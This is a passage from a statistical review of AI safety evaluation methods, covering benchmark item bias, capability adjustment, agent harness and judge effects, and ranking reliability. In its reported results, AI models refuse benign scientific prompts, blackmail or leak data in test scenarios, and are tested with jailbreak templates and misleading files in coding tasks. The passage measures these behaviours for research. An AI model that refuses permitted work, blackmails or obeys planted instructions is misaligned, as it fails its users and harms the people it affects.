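The developers in RefusalBench also differed in which prompts their models refused. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of the benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing enzymes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 57% of the structure-prediction prompts and 97% of the prompts that asked for bioinformatics scripts. DeepSeek R1's pattern of refusals correlated negatively with that of every Claude model.

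Psychologists study such interactions under the name differential item functioning. An item functions differently if test-takers from two groups pass it at different rates even though they have the same overall tendency. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for this in HarmBench, using results for 81 models and 398 items from the HELM Safety leaderboard. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, the only two developers with at least eight models each. Their main method, the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, works like this:

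1. Fit an item response model and estimate every model's overall tendency.

2. Sort the models into three bands by tendency.

3. Choose an item. In each band, count the OpenAI passes (A) and failures (B) and the Anthropic passes (C) and failures (D). Call the total N.

4. Calculate A × D / N in each band and add up the results. Do the same with B × C / N.

5. Divide the first sum by the second. The result is the odds of a pass for OpenAI's models relative to Anthropic's, at matched tendencies. A value of 1 means no difference.

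6. Repeat for every item.

Here is an invented item with the study's numbers of models:

| Band | OpenAI pass / fail | Anthropic pass / fail | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 / 4 | 2 / 1 | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| Middle | 4 / 4 | 3 / 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| High | 6 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sum | 12 / 9 | 9 / 2 | 0.56 | 2.25 |

The odds ratio is 0.56/2.25, or about a quarter, so this item seems harder for OpenAI's models than for equally safe Anthropic models. But the result is very sensitive to single responses. If the one Anthropic failure in the middle band had been a pass, the odds ratio would be about a twelfth.

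With 398 items, some large differences will arise by chance. Stewart and colleagues simulated 5,000 response tables in which developers had no special strengths or weaknesses on any item. They ran the same procedure on each table and recorded its largest difference. They flagged an item in the real data only if its difference exceeded the largest difference in 95% of the simulated tables.

This method can't detect an overall difference between developers. If every Anthropic model were one unit safer on every item, step 1 would give them tendencies one unit higher, and step 2 would match them with equally safe OpenAI models, so no item would stand out. For example, in Stewart and colleagues' comparison, closed models passed 77.6% of the time and open-weight models 50.7%, a gap of about 1.2 log-odds units, but the procedure flagged no items.

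OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had similar average pass rates, 86.6% and 88.9%, but the procedure flagged 13 items. A second method, which uses each model's estimated tendency directly instead of sorting models into bands, flagged 17.

### Why most of the flags disappear

HarmBench contains 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests with a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart and colleagues estimated a separate tendency for each type of request and matched models on it, Mantel–Haenszel flags fell from 13 to one, and the second method's flags fell from 17 to two.

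Suppose OpenAI's models have a tendency of 2 on copyright items and 1 on direct requests, while Anthropic's have 1 and 2. With equal numbers of each item type, both developers average 1.5, so matching on the overall tendency pairs them. Every copyright item then looks easier for OpenAI's models, and every direct request looks easier for Anthropic's. Matching on the copyright tendency instead pairs OpenAI's models with Anthropic models that are equally good at copyright items, and the flags disappear.

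The developers in this example differ, but the narrower matching removes the flags by absorbing that difference into the tendencies. Stewart and colleagues therefore say that the drop in flags is consistent with a single score having mixed several kinds of behavior, but doesn't rule out real developer differences within each kind. A developer comparison should probably report the tendencies for each type of request as well as the flags, since a developer's strength across a whole category would show up only in the tendencies.

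HarmBench's single score seems to mix different behaviors. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses and tried to predict them. A statistical model with separate tendencies for direct, contextual and copyright requests predicted better than any with just one tendency. Separating direct from contextual requests still helped after they removed the copyright items. They suggest that reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the language model memorized it, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

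The drop from 13 flags to one also makes the developers look more alike than the rest of the results suggest. With a looser cutoff that allows a 5% chance of a false flag on each item, about 20 of the 398 items should be flagged by chance. The single score produced 94 flags at this cutoff, and the three narrower scores together produced 50. Some differences on individual items may remain, each too small or too uncertain to pass the strict test. When Stewart and colleagues grouped the items by subject instead, the strict test flagged two cybercrime items.

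Some of the original 13 flags may also be unreliable. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model with a single tendency, so the two-parameter model should fit the data at least as well. It fitted much worse, probably because the software failed to find a good solution. If the matching used that fit, it may have put some equally safe AI models in different bands.

The simulations also treated the models as independent, but several are closely related. The 21 OpenAI models include three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and four of the 11 Anthropic entries are two models, each tested with and without extended reasoning. If one model has a quirk on an item, its near-copies probably share it, and the procedure counts the same quirk several times. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the number of flags. Google, which competes with both developers in the comparison,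 funded the study and employs three of its authors.

### Adjusting for capability

Developers also differ in how capable their models are. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues ranked on several benchmarks, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm safety score but the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so some of this apparent safety may be incompetence. Adding capability to the developer-level model separates the two:

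model tendency = developer effect + κ × capability + remaining deviation

Here κ is the change in tendency per unit of capability. The developer effect now compares models of equal capability, which makes sense only if the developers' models overlap in capability. If all of A's models are stronger than all of B's, the comparison depends on extending the fitted line to capability levels where at least one developer has no models.

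Adjusting for capability also changes what the comparison measures. Developers largely choose how capable their models are, and the adjustment removes any effect of that choice on safety. Someone asking whether a developer's safety training is better than its competitors' would want this, but someone deciding which product to allow into a hospital probably would not.

Adjusting for capability removes only part of its effect on safety results if capability is measured poorly. Suppose A's models are one unit more capable than B's, each unit of capability adds one unit of safety, and the developers don't otherwise differ in safety. If 30% of the variation in measured capability within each developer is noise, the adjustment removes only 0.7 units of the difference, and A still appears 0.3 units safer. Wang and colleagues measured capability with GPQA and the general-knowledge test MMLU. Neither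 covers planning or tool use, which probably affect how an agent behaves.

They gave two safety tests to about 40 models. One presents fictional scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or leak information, and scores how often it avoids doing so. The other puts 50 forbidden requests into three known jailbreak templates. To compare developers, they ranked the models by safety and by capability, then used the capability ranks to predict the safety ranks. The prediction errors show whether a model is safer or less safe than its capability would suggest. Finally, they measured how much of the variation in these errors lay between developers, using the seven developers with at least three models each:

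| | Blackmail and leaking | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation between developers | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Effect size corrected for chance | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Range when leaving out one developer | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.41 to 0.69 |

The correction accounts for the differences that would appear even between random groups. Assigning 33 models at random to seven groups would put about 19% of the variation between the groups on average. The corrected figures are still substantial, and no single developer accounts for them. Three models with similar capability scores illustrate the differences between developers: OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking 99% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.3 70%, and DeepSeek-V3 19%.

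These effect sizes don't show which developer is safest or why. Wang and colleagues present them as descriptions of one set of models and make no causal claim. They calculate no p-value for the developer differences, and they treat their whole study as exploratory because they planned its later stages after seeing earlier results. Their two-step adjustment may also remove too much of the difference between developers. If the developers with the most capable models happen to train them more carefully, the first step attributes part of the effect of that care to capability. Estimating κ and the developer effects together would avoid this, because κ would then depend only on comparisons between models from the same developer.

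However, those comparisons produce inconsistent results. On the blackmail and leaking test, more capable models tended to be safer at Anthropic and OpenAI (correlations of 0.71 and 0.59) but less safe at Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba (−0.40 to −1.00). If these differences are real, no single κ is right for every developer, and the gap between two developers depends on the capability level at which an analyst compares them. But each correlation rests on only four to eight models, and with four models, a perfect correlation in either direction occurs by chance one time in 12.

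### Stability within model families

A developer effect estimated from past models helps predict the next one only if the developer's models stay similar, and Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) report in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* that they do. They collected over seven million responses from 21 open-weight models and measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced unsafe content in response to harmful ones. The two rates were almost unrelated across models (a correlation of −0.03), so at least two effects should be estimated for each developer, one for each kind of error.

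On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Meta's Llama models refused harmless prompts fairly often in every generation, from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Alibaba's Qwen models rarely refused them in any generation. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that post-training, when companies teach models how to respond to users, shapes safety behavior more than architecture or size does. But successive models in a family usually share much besides post-training, including data and design, so stable refusal rates alone can't identify the cause.

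The statistical evidence for stability is also weak. The difference between the two families had a p-value of 0.07 for refusals of harmless prompts and 0.14 for unsafe responses. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six models, three from each family, so even seven million responses were not enough to establish whether the families differ. The Llama models' rates of unsafe responses also stayed below 0.12%, so a model's rate could double and still look stable in percentage points.

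RefusalBench shows that refusals can stay stable or change between versions of one developer's model. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 disagreed on only six of 703 matched attempts, three in each direction. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that version 4.6 had mostly answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt changed the other way. Its refusal rate on benign prompts rose by 1.9 log-odds units, more than the 1.7-unit gap between Anthropic's models and other developers' models on those prompts.

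## Experiments that change the agent software

Even when all the models receive the same prompts, a gap between two companies' scores may come from their harnesses, the software around the models. A factorial experiment separates differences between harnesses from differences between models by running every model on every task in every harness. An analyst can then break each result into parts:

result = overall average + model + harness + task + interactions + residual

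The model, harness and task terms are called main effects. A harness's main effect is its average over all models and tasks minus the overall average. An interaction is what remains of a particular combination's average after subtracting the overall average and the main effects, and the residual is the variation between attempts at the same combination. When every combination has the same number of attempts, the variances of these parts add up to the total variance, so each part accounts for a share of it.

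In this invented example, each percentage is the share of safe responses over many attempts:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| B's model | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Company A's model is 20 points safer than company B's in harness 1 but 20 points less safe in harness 2. The models tie on average, and switching harnesses has no average effect, so the only systematic variation is the interaction between model and harness. An evaluator who used only harness 1 would mistake this interaction for a developer effect. If each company tested its model only in the harness that suits it best, both would report 90%, and nobody would learn that the ranking depends on the harness.

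The interaction is also a small part of the total variance. Each attempt is scored 0 or 1, so an overall pass rate of 80% gives a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Each combination's pass rate differs from the overall rate by 10 points, which contributes 0.1² = 0.01, or about 6% of the total. The other 94% is variation between attempts at the same combination.

### Six models in four set-ups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* reports a factorial experiment of this kind, with 60,112 scored responses from six models. Each model answered the same questions in four set-ups:

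- In a direct call, the model answered once, with no harness.
- In ReAct, it could reason and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search for up to five rounds.
- In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticized the answer, and the first copy could revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the answers.

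The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for truthfulness, and a third set for sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which check that a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The variance split up as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
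| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Harness-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-by-harness interaction | 0.5% |
| Harness | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

(The shares don't quite add up to 100%, presumably because Gemini 3 Pro has no valid sycophancy results.)

The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variance, about 33 times as much as the choice of harness. Most of that 15.1% doesn't affect comparisons between developers, because a benchmark's difficulty cancels out if all the models are tested on it. Only interactions that involve the model can change a ranking. The model's interactions with benchmark and with harness, plus about 0.8% for the three-way interaction that the table leaves in the residual, add up to 3.2% of the variance, about twice the 1.5% for overall differences between models.

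The residual includes differences in item difficulty within a benchmark as well as chance, because the analysis has no term for individual items and each model answered each item once per set-up.

### A small share and a 47-point change

Averaged over models and benchmarks, the share of safe responses was 75.9% with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent harness and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce therefore produced about one more unsafe response than direct calls for every 14 questions. But the variance of the four averages is about 0.0009, compared with 0.19 for single responses, so differences between the four setups account for just under 0.5% of the variance. Variance is calculated from squared differences, which makes an effect of a few percentage points look tiny next to the variation in yes-or-no outcomes.

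Some models' scores changed much more than the average. On TruthfulQA, DeepSeek V3.2 lost 37.8 points with map-reduce and gained 9.7 with the multi-agent harness, a range of 47.5 points. This is the largest range among 23 model-benchmark pairs, so it isn't typical, but it is too large to be luck because each score comes from about 800 questions and has a standard error of less than 2 points. Across benchmarks, DeepSeek's average range was 27.7 points and Gemini's was 6.1.

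Some of the changes cancel out in the average, as in the invented example. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of independent answers from Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the five-model average rose by only 0.4 points. Opus led GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points with direct calls but trailed it by 13.6 with map-reduce, so the harness could determine whether a comparison of developers on these questions favors Anthropic or OpenAI.

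The experiment's author built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, which may have given that model an advantage. With Opus's results excluded, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points, compared with 7.3 in the full data.

### What the harness did to the questions

Part of the map-reduce effect came from a change in question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When the model split up a question, it usually left out the answer options, so the workers (the separate calls that handled the sub-questions) answered without them. In a trace of 150 questions, 75 of the original inputs appeared to contain answer options, compared with at most five inputs at any worker position. The final call received the original question and its options, along with the workers' responses.

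To test how much this mattered, *Safety Under Scaffolding* compares ordinary map-reduce with a version that gave every worker the options. The test used 100 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Safe or correct, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
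| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options seem to explain nearly all of the loss for Opus, but they explain none of it for Llama 4. The new version also included an instruction for the workers to take the options into account, which may explain part of the recovery.

An earlier post about the experiment, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, went further and concluded that the harness finding "was actually a format finding." This conclusion rested partly on a separate test of 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Models gave independent answers to 33.7% of the sycophancy questions in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. GPT-5.2 ranked first in one format and Opus in the other. Adding a harness barely changed the overall scores within either format.

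But every worker in that test saw the whole question, including any options, so the test shows that format matters but not how much of the map-reduce decline it caused. The two formats were also scored differently, one by a fixed rule and the other by a language model. The later paper therefore calls the loss of options a plausible explanation for part of the decline.

The instructions inside a harness can matter as much as its structure. In another experiment, three harnesses made the same four calls to a model and differed only in how strongly the prompts were worded when asking it to look for errors. Strong instructions to check for bias lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss was on questions where the passage gave the answer but the models now answered that they couldn't tell. Strong instructions to check for misconceptions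 raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 18.7 points. A finding that "a review step improves safety" may therefore apply only to the prompt wording and benchmark that were tested.

Some harness effects come from scoring errors rather than changes in the model's answers. While testing commercial agent software, the author found a 48-point gap between two products on a set of factual questions. The scoring program searched for a capital letter and treated the "I" in "I can determine that" as the chosen option. This mostly affected the product that tended to elicit long sentences, since the other tended to elicit single letters. Fixing the error reduced the gap to 15 points.

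### Coding agents and capability

Multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how agents behave when they edit files and run programs. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in five coding harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It ran 51 of the 55 possible combinations on 212 software tasks that contain a safety risk. In some tasks the user asks for something prohibited, and in others a file or documentation is written to mislead the agent.

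Programs check what the agent did, for example whether a fake password reached an outside server. Each risky task has a twin that requires similar work without the risk. A risky task counts toward the safety score of a model and agent software combination only if that combination can complete the twin, so that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for safety. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code completed 92.0% of the twins and caused verified harm on 20.9% of the risky tasks that counted.

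The rule complicates comparisons because different combinations are tested on different sets of tasks. If the tasks that weak models can complete also have more obvious traps, those models get an easier safety test. Comparing two combinations only on tasks whose twins both combinations completed would avoid this.

Feng and colleagues report that the choice of harness affected safety more in stronger models, while weaker models remained vulnerable in every harness. In a factorial analysis, this would be an interaction between harness and capability. The way they built the tasks may have contributed to this interaction. They adjusted each task with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, aiming for a version in which that model caused the harm but completed the twin. This favors traps that catch weak models, at least in the harness used for the adjustments.

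*Safety Under Scaffolding* found a different pattern. Gemini had the highest average safety score and changed least between set-ups, while DeepSeek had the lowest and changed most. The results don't contradict each other, because safety scores don't measure capability and that study mostly used short questions. But they suggest that a model's sensitivity to harnesses on one kind of test doesn't reliably predict its sensitivity on another.

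### Running the same thing again

Even with the model, task and harness fixed, an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured this variation on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the redshift of galaxies from images and predicting how RNA folds. They varied five things:

- how much information the agent received about the specialized software it needed
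- whether it wrote out its reasoning and kept it for later steps
- how strongly the prompt told it to check its answer
- how much time it had
- which of three sizes of the model Qwen3.5 it used

This gave 432 configurations for each task. The released data contain more than 18,000 runs, enough for about ten runs of each configuration on each task. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Unlike the 77.6% residual in the safety experiment, this figure is a direct estimate of run-to-run noise.

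If the other 46% reflects real differences between configurations, averaging ten independent runs of each would reduce the noise from 54% of the variance to about 10%. An evaluator who ran each configuration only once would often rank them by luck.

The same concern applies to claims about which models are most sensitive to their harness, because noise makes harnesses look more different than they are. The 86,496 trials in V3AST-Bench amount to four attempts per task in each combination. If a model's true harm rate were 20% in all five harnesses, one attempt at each of the 212 risky tasks would still produce an average gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest measured rates, assuming independent attempts. Four attempts per task would reduce that gap to about 3 points. A larger spread for strong models than for weak ones is therefore evidence of greater sensitivity only if the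 difference exceeds what chance would produce.

Wiedmann and colleagues also found that the information given to the agent had the largest effect, more than time or model size. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it. Giving the agent a dedicated checking tool changed how much it checked its work, but telling it to check hardly did. These experiments measured scientific success with models from a single developer, so they don't estimate how noisy safety scores are or how much developers differ.

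### Why more tasks may not make a ranking reliable

Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, uses variance components to estimate how well a result would hold under new conditions. A variance component is the variance due to one main effect or interaction. The analyst first decides what to rank, then treats the study's tasks and harnesses as a sample from a larger population of similar ones.

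Hardy and colleagues apply this to the agent leaderboard data discussed earlier. For ranking models on one benchmark, the reliability is:

V_m / (V_m + V_mt/T + V_mh/H + V_r/(T × H))

Here V_m is the variance between models, V_mt is the model-by-task interaction, V_mh is the model-by-harness interaction and V_r is the remaining variation. T and H are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. A reliability of 1 means the models' measured averages match their averages over all tasks and harnesses of the same kind, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The main effects of tasks and harnesses don't appear because every model faces the same ones.

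Suppose V_m, V_mt and V_mh are all 1 and V_r is 3.29, the usual figure for chance variation on the log-odds scale. Then:

| Design | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 50 tasks in one harness | 0.48 |
| Unlimited tasks in one harness | 0.50 |
| 25 tasks in each of two harnesses | 0.62 |

The last design uses the same 25 tasks twice, so it requires 50 runs per model, as the first does. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by T. We can't use more tasks to tell whether a model did well because of the particular harness, just as we couldn't use more prompts to tell how a developer's next model would behave.

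In the leaderboard data, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across nine benchmarks. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised it by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing test, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Rankings of complete systems, each consisting of a model and its harness, had a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 in the same data. A system's ranking should include any advantage its model gets from a particular harness. A company choosing between finished coding agents could therefore trust the leaderboards much more than someone comparing the developers' models could.

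Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two randomly chosen harnesses would agree on the ranking of models. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results. But each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for the Online-Mind2Web estimate is 0.004 to 0.577.

Using more kinds of tasks can also help. For ranking models across many kinds of agent work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. On four benchmarks they had left out, their adjusted model estimates agreed with the rankings better than simple average scores did, although three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models. All these benchmarks measure task success, and safety may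 be less consistent across benchmarks, as the conflict between HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard suggests.

The safety experiment gives some support for that worry. When *Safety Under Scaffolding* treats both benchmarks and harnesses as samples, the reliability of an overall safety score is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. Five models are too few to tell whether the score is useless or quite reliable. Testing with eight harnesses and 12 benchmarks would raise the estimated reliability to only 0.51, mainly because models differed in which benchmarks they did well on.

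### Variance shares depend on the sample

A variance share depends on which models, tasks and harnesses are in the experiment. The 0.5% for harnesses comes almost entirely from map-reduce. Without it, the remaining harnesses average 75.9%, 75.1% and 75.0%, and the harness share would fall to about 0.01%. Adding three more harnesses that discard answer options would raise the share.

The benchmark share depends just as heavily on the inclusion of the sycophancy questions. With direct calls, the models passed 90.8% of the BBQ questions, 83.5% of TruthfulQA, 74.5% of the refusal questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. Benchmarks explain about 21% of the variance in those responses, but only about 3% without the sycophancy questions. The 33-fold ratio between benchmarks and harnesses therefore largely compares the effect of one hard benchmark with that of one disruptive harness.

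Corrections to the data changed the results too. In the earlier post, benchmarks accounted for 19.3% of the variance and harnesses for 0.4%, and the estimated reliability of an overall score was 0.000. Later corrections included removing 2,000 sycophancy responses that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Excluding the whole sycophancy benchmark would raise the reliability estimate from 0.251 to 0.58.

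An analysis can also assign variance only to the factors it includes. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and split the variance by benchmark, model architecture, contributor and type of deployment or tuning. Contributors, the people or organizations that submitted the models, accounted for about 9% of the variance relevant to rankings. This resembles a developer effect, but it also includes differences in documentation and in where the models came from. The analysis has no term for harnesses, so it assigns them no variance.

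## Experiments that change the judge

Testing a different judge is simpler than testing a different harness because the new judge can grade stored responses. When several judges grade the same text, any difference between their verdicts comes from the judges. To test a different harness, an evaluator has to run the models again, and the models' behavior varies from run to run.

Judge severity enters the additive model as one more term:

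log-odds that a judge passes a response = model tendency − latent difficulty − judge severity

Suppose one judge passes 88% of a set of responses and another, one unit more severe, passes 73% of them. If the severe judge grades all the chemistry items and the lenient judge grades everything else, the chemistry items will look one unit harder than they are. If the severe judge grades B's models and the lenient judge grades A's, B will look one unit less safe than it is.

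### Quality, severity and thresholds

Many judges give grades instead of a simple pass or fail. The many-facet Rasch model, which educational researchers developed for exams with several examiners, handles this with an equation for each pair of neighboring grades:

log(chance of grade k / chance of grade k − 1) = q_r − s_j − t_k

Here q_r is the quality of response r, which in a safety test means how safe the response is, and s_j is the severity of judge j. The threshold t_k sets how hard it is to get grade k instead of the grade below. The zero points are arbitrary, so analysts usually make the thresholds average zero and set a reference judge's severity to zero.

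Suppose the grades are "unsafe", "borderline" and "safe", worth 0, 1 and 2, with thresholds of −1 and 1. A response of quality 1 would then get these grades:

| Judge severity | Unsafe | Borderline | Safe | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 1.4 |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 1.0 |

An analyst can compare developers by replacing q_r with the evaluated model's tendency minus the item's difficulty. The usual version of the statistical model uses the same thresholds for every judge, so it would fit badly if one judge avoided "borderline" and another used it constantly.

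Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fitted the model to grades that 12 language models gave to 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human grades and the most severe averaged 189 points below them. The judges' correlations with the human grades would not reveal this gap, because subtracting the same number of points from every grade leaves a correlation unchanged. All 12 correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56.

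Assigning each judge a single severity may also be too simple. On two of four sets of English essays, all 11 judges that graded them were harsher on the stronger essays, relative to a human grader. On another set, most judges did the opposite. If a safety judge behaved like this, its severity would depend on how good a developer's responses were, so it would not cancel out when comparing developers.

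### A regression with interactions

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose a Bayesian regression that can include interactions as well as severity. One version has these terms:

latent score = baseline + judge + model + item + judge-by-item interaction

A harsh judge has a negative judge effect. The judge-by-item terms show whether a judge is unusually harsh or lenient on particular prompts. Another version replaces these with judge-by-model terms, which can reveal whether a judge favors models from its own family.

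The regression converts the latent score into grades with a series of cutpoints, c_k:

log-odds of grade k or lower = c_k − latent score

The many-facet Rasch model compares each grade with the one below it, while this regression compares all grades up to k with all grades above k. Severities from the two models are therefore not directly comparable.

The interaction terms create another identification problem because Dubois and colleagues do not require a judge's interactions with the items to average zero. An analyst could make a judge half a unit more lenient in general and half a unit harsher on every item without changing any predicted grade. Only the prior, a bell curve centered on zero for each effect, determines how much of the judge's behavior counts as general severity. Requiring the interactions to average zero would fix this.

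Judges can disagree about almost every grade and still largely agree about which responses are better. Dubois and colleagues describe an example in which simulated humans consistently gave higher grades than simulated language models. This pushed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, below zero. After they removed each judge's estimated severity, alpha rose substantially. They used only simulated data, so their results don't show how biased real judges are.

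### Which judges need to grade which responses

The amount of overlap needed depends on what the analyst wants to estimate:

| Quantity | Overlap needed |
|---|---|
| Severity, with a separate quality for each response | A chain of shared responses connects all the judges |
| Severity, with only model and item terms | A chain of shared models and items connects the judges, and each judge gets a random selection of the responses |
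| Judge-by-item interaction | At least two judges each grade several responses to at least two of the same items |
| Judge-by-model interaction | At least two judges each grade several responses from at least two of the same models |

These are minimums, and estimates from so few judges would be imprecise. Since regrading stored responses takes few resources, it is usually best to have every judge grade every response.

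### Twelve prompts for one judge

A judge model's prompt can also change how severely it grades. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 different prompts. All the prompts defined harm the same way. Six had the judge assess each claim separately, and six had it give one overall verdict. Half of each group also described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations came in three wordings.

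These are the shares of responses that Sonnet called harmful under the prompts with the lowest and highest averages:

| Model | Most lenient prompt | Strictest prompt | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 1.4 |
| GLM-5 | 8.3% | 23.0% | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.8% | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.5% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

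If the prompts differed only in severity, every model's log-odds would change by about the same amount. The figures for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax rest on very few harmful verdicts, but the pattern suggests an interaction between prompt and model. These two prompts rank the six models identically, but the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 is 10 percentage points under one and 32 under the other. Some other prompts change the ranking. For example, GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet with one prompt (26.6% versus 19.4%) and slightly safer with another (15.0% versus 16.8%).

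Most of the change came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The share of harmful verdicts on these requests varied by 39.6 points across the judge prompts, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the average rate over the six models moved. Models that wrote more borderline responses to these requests were presumably affected most.

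Zhang also ran an experiment with three judge models, but each judge got different prompts. The last column below averages Sonnet's results for the same prompts in the main experiment:

| Judge | Prompts | Harmful verdicts | Sonnet with the same prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claim by claim, wordings 1 and 2 | 7.9% | 7.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | Overall verdict, wordings 1 and 2 | 8.6% | 11.6% |
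| GLM-5 | Both types, wording 3 | 14.2% | 17.0% |

Sonnet was stricter than either of the other judges when given the same prompts, even though the raw rates make it look the most lenient and GLM-5 the strictest. GLM-5 looked strict because it got the wording that also made Sonnet strict. Zhang acknowledges that this experiment can't cleanly separate the judge's effect from the prompt's.

### How much of a score comes from the judge

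Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated variance components for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, which funded the work. Three judges graded 141 responses from four models, using several wordings of the judge prompt. The main sources of variance in the average score were:

| Source | Share of variance |
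|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judge-by-response interaction | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-prompt interaction | 12.4% |

These shares describe uncertainty about the benchmark's average, so they can't be compared with the harness's 0.5% share of the variance in single responses. Collecting more responses doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of judge or harness. Messing estimates that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

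The prompt's wording contributed less than 0.5% by itself because its effects mostly averaged out across the judges. Those effects differed from judge to judge, so the judge-by-prompt share is much larger. This fits Zhang's finding that wording can matter a lot when there is only one judge.

The benchmark could still be good at comparing models despite the large judge share. If the same judges grade every model, their general severity affects all the scores. The comparison depends more on the judge-by-model interaction, which Messing's analysis doesn't estimate.

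Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, compared the effect of the judge with those of the target (the model under test) and the auditor (a model that plays the user and writes the follow-up questions). They used eight Norwegian scenarios and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, each in its normal form and in a version with its refusal behavior removed. For each factor they calculated:

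partial eta-squared = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

The result was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures needn't add up to 1 because they are not shares of one total. Including models that can't refuse makes it easier for the target to rank first, but the target also ranked first among the normal models alone (0.86, against 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge). All the targets came from one model family, so the figures don't measure how much developers differ.

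Gautam and colleagues argue that most of the judge's effect cancels when an evaluator compares targets, while the auditor's effect does not. They did not measure how much of the judge's effect cancels, and the eta-squared values can't establish their claim because the analysis has no interactions. For example, an auditor that lowered every target's score by 20 points would have a large eta-squared, but its effect would cancel completely. The better evidence about auditors is that the strongest one, GPT-5, nearly erased the differences between the normal models' scores.

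### Levels and differences

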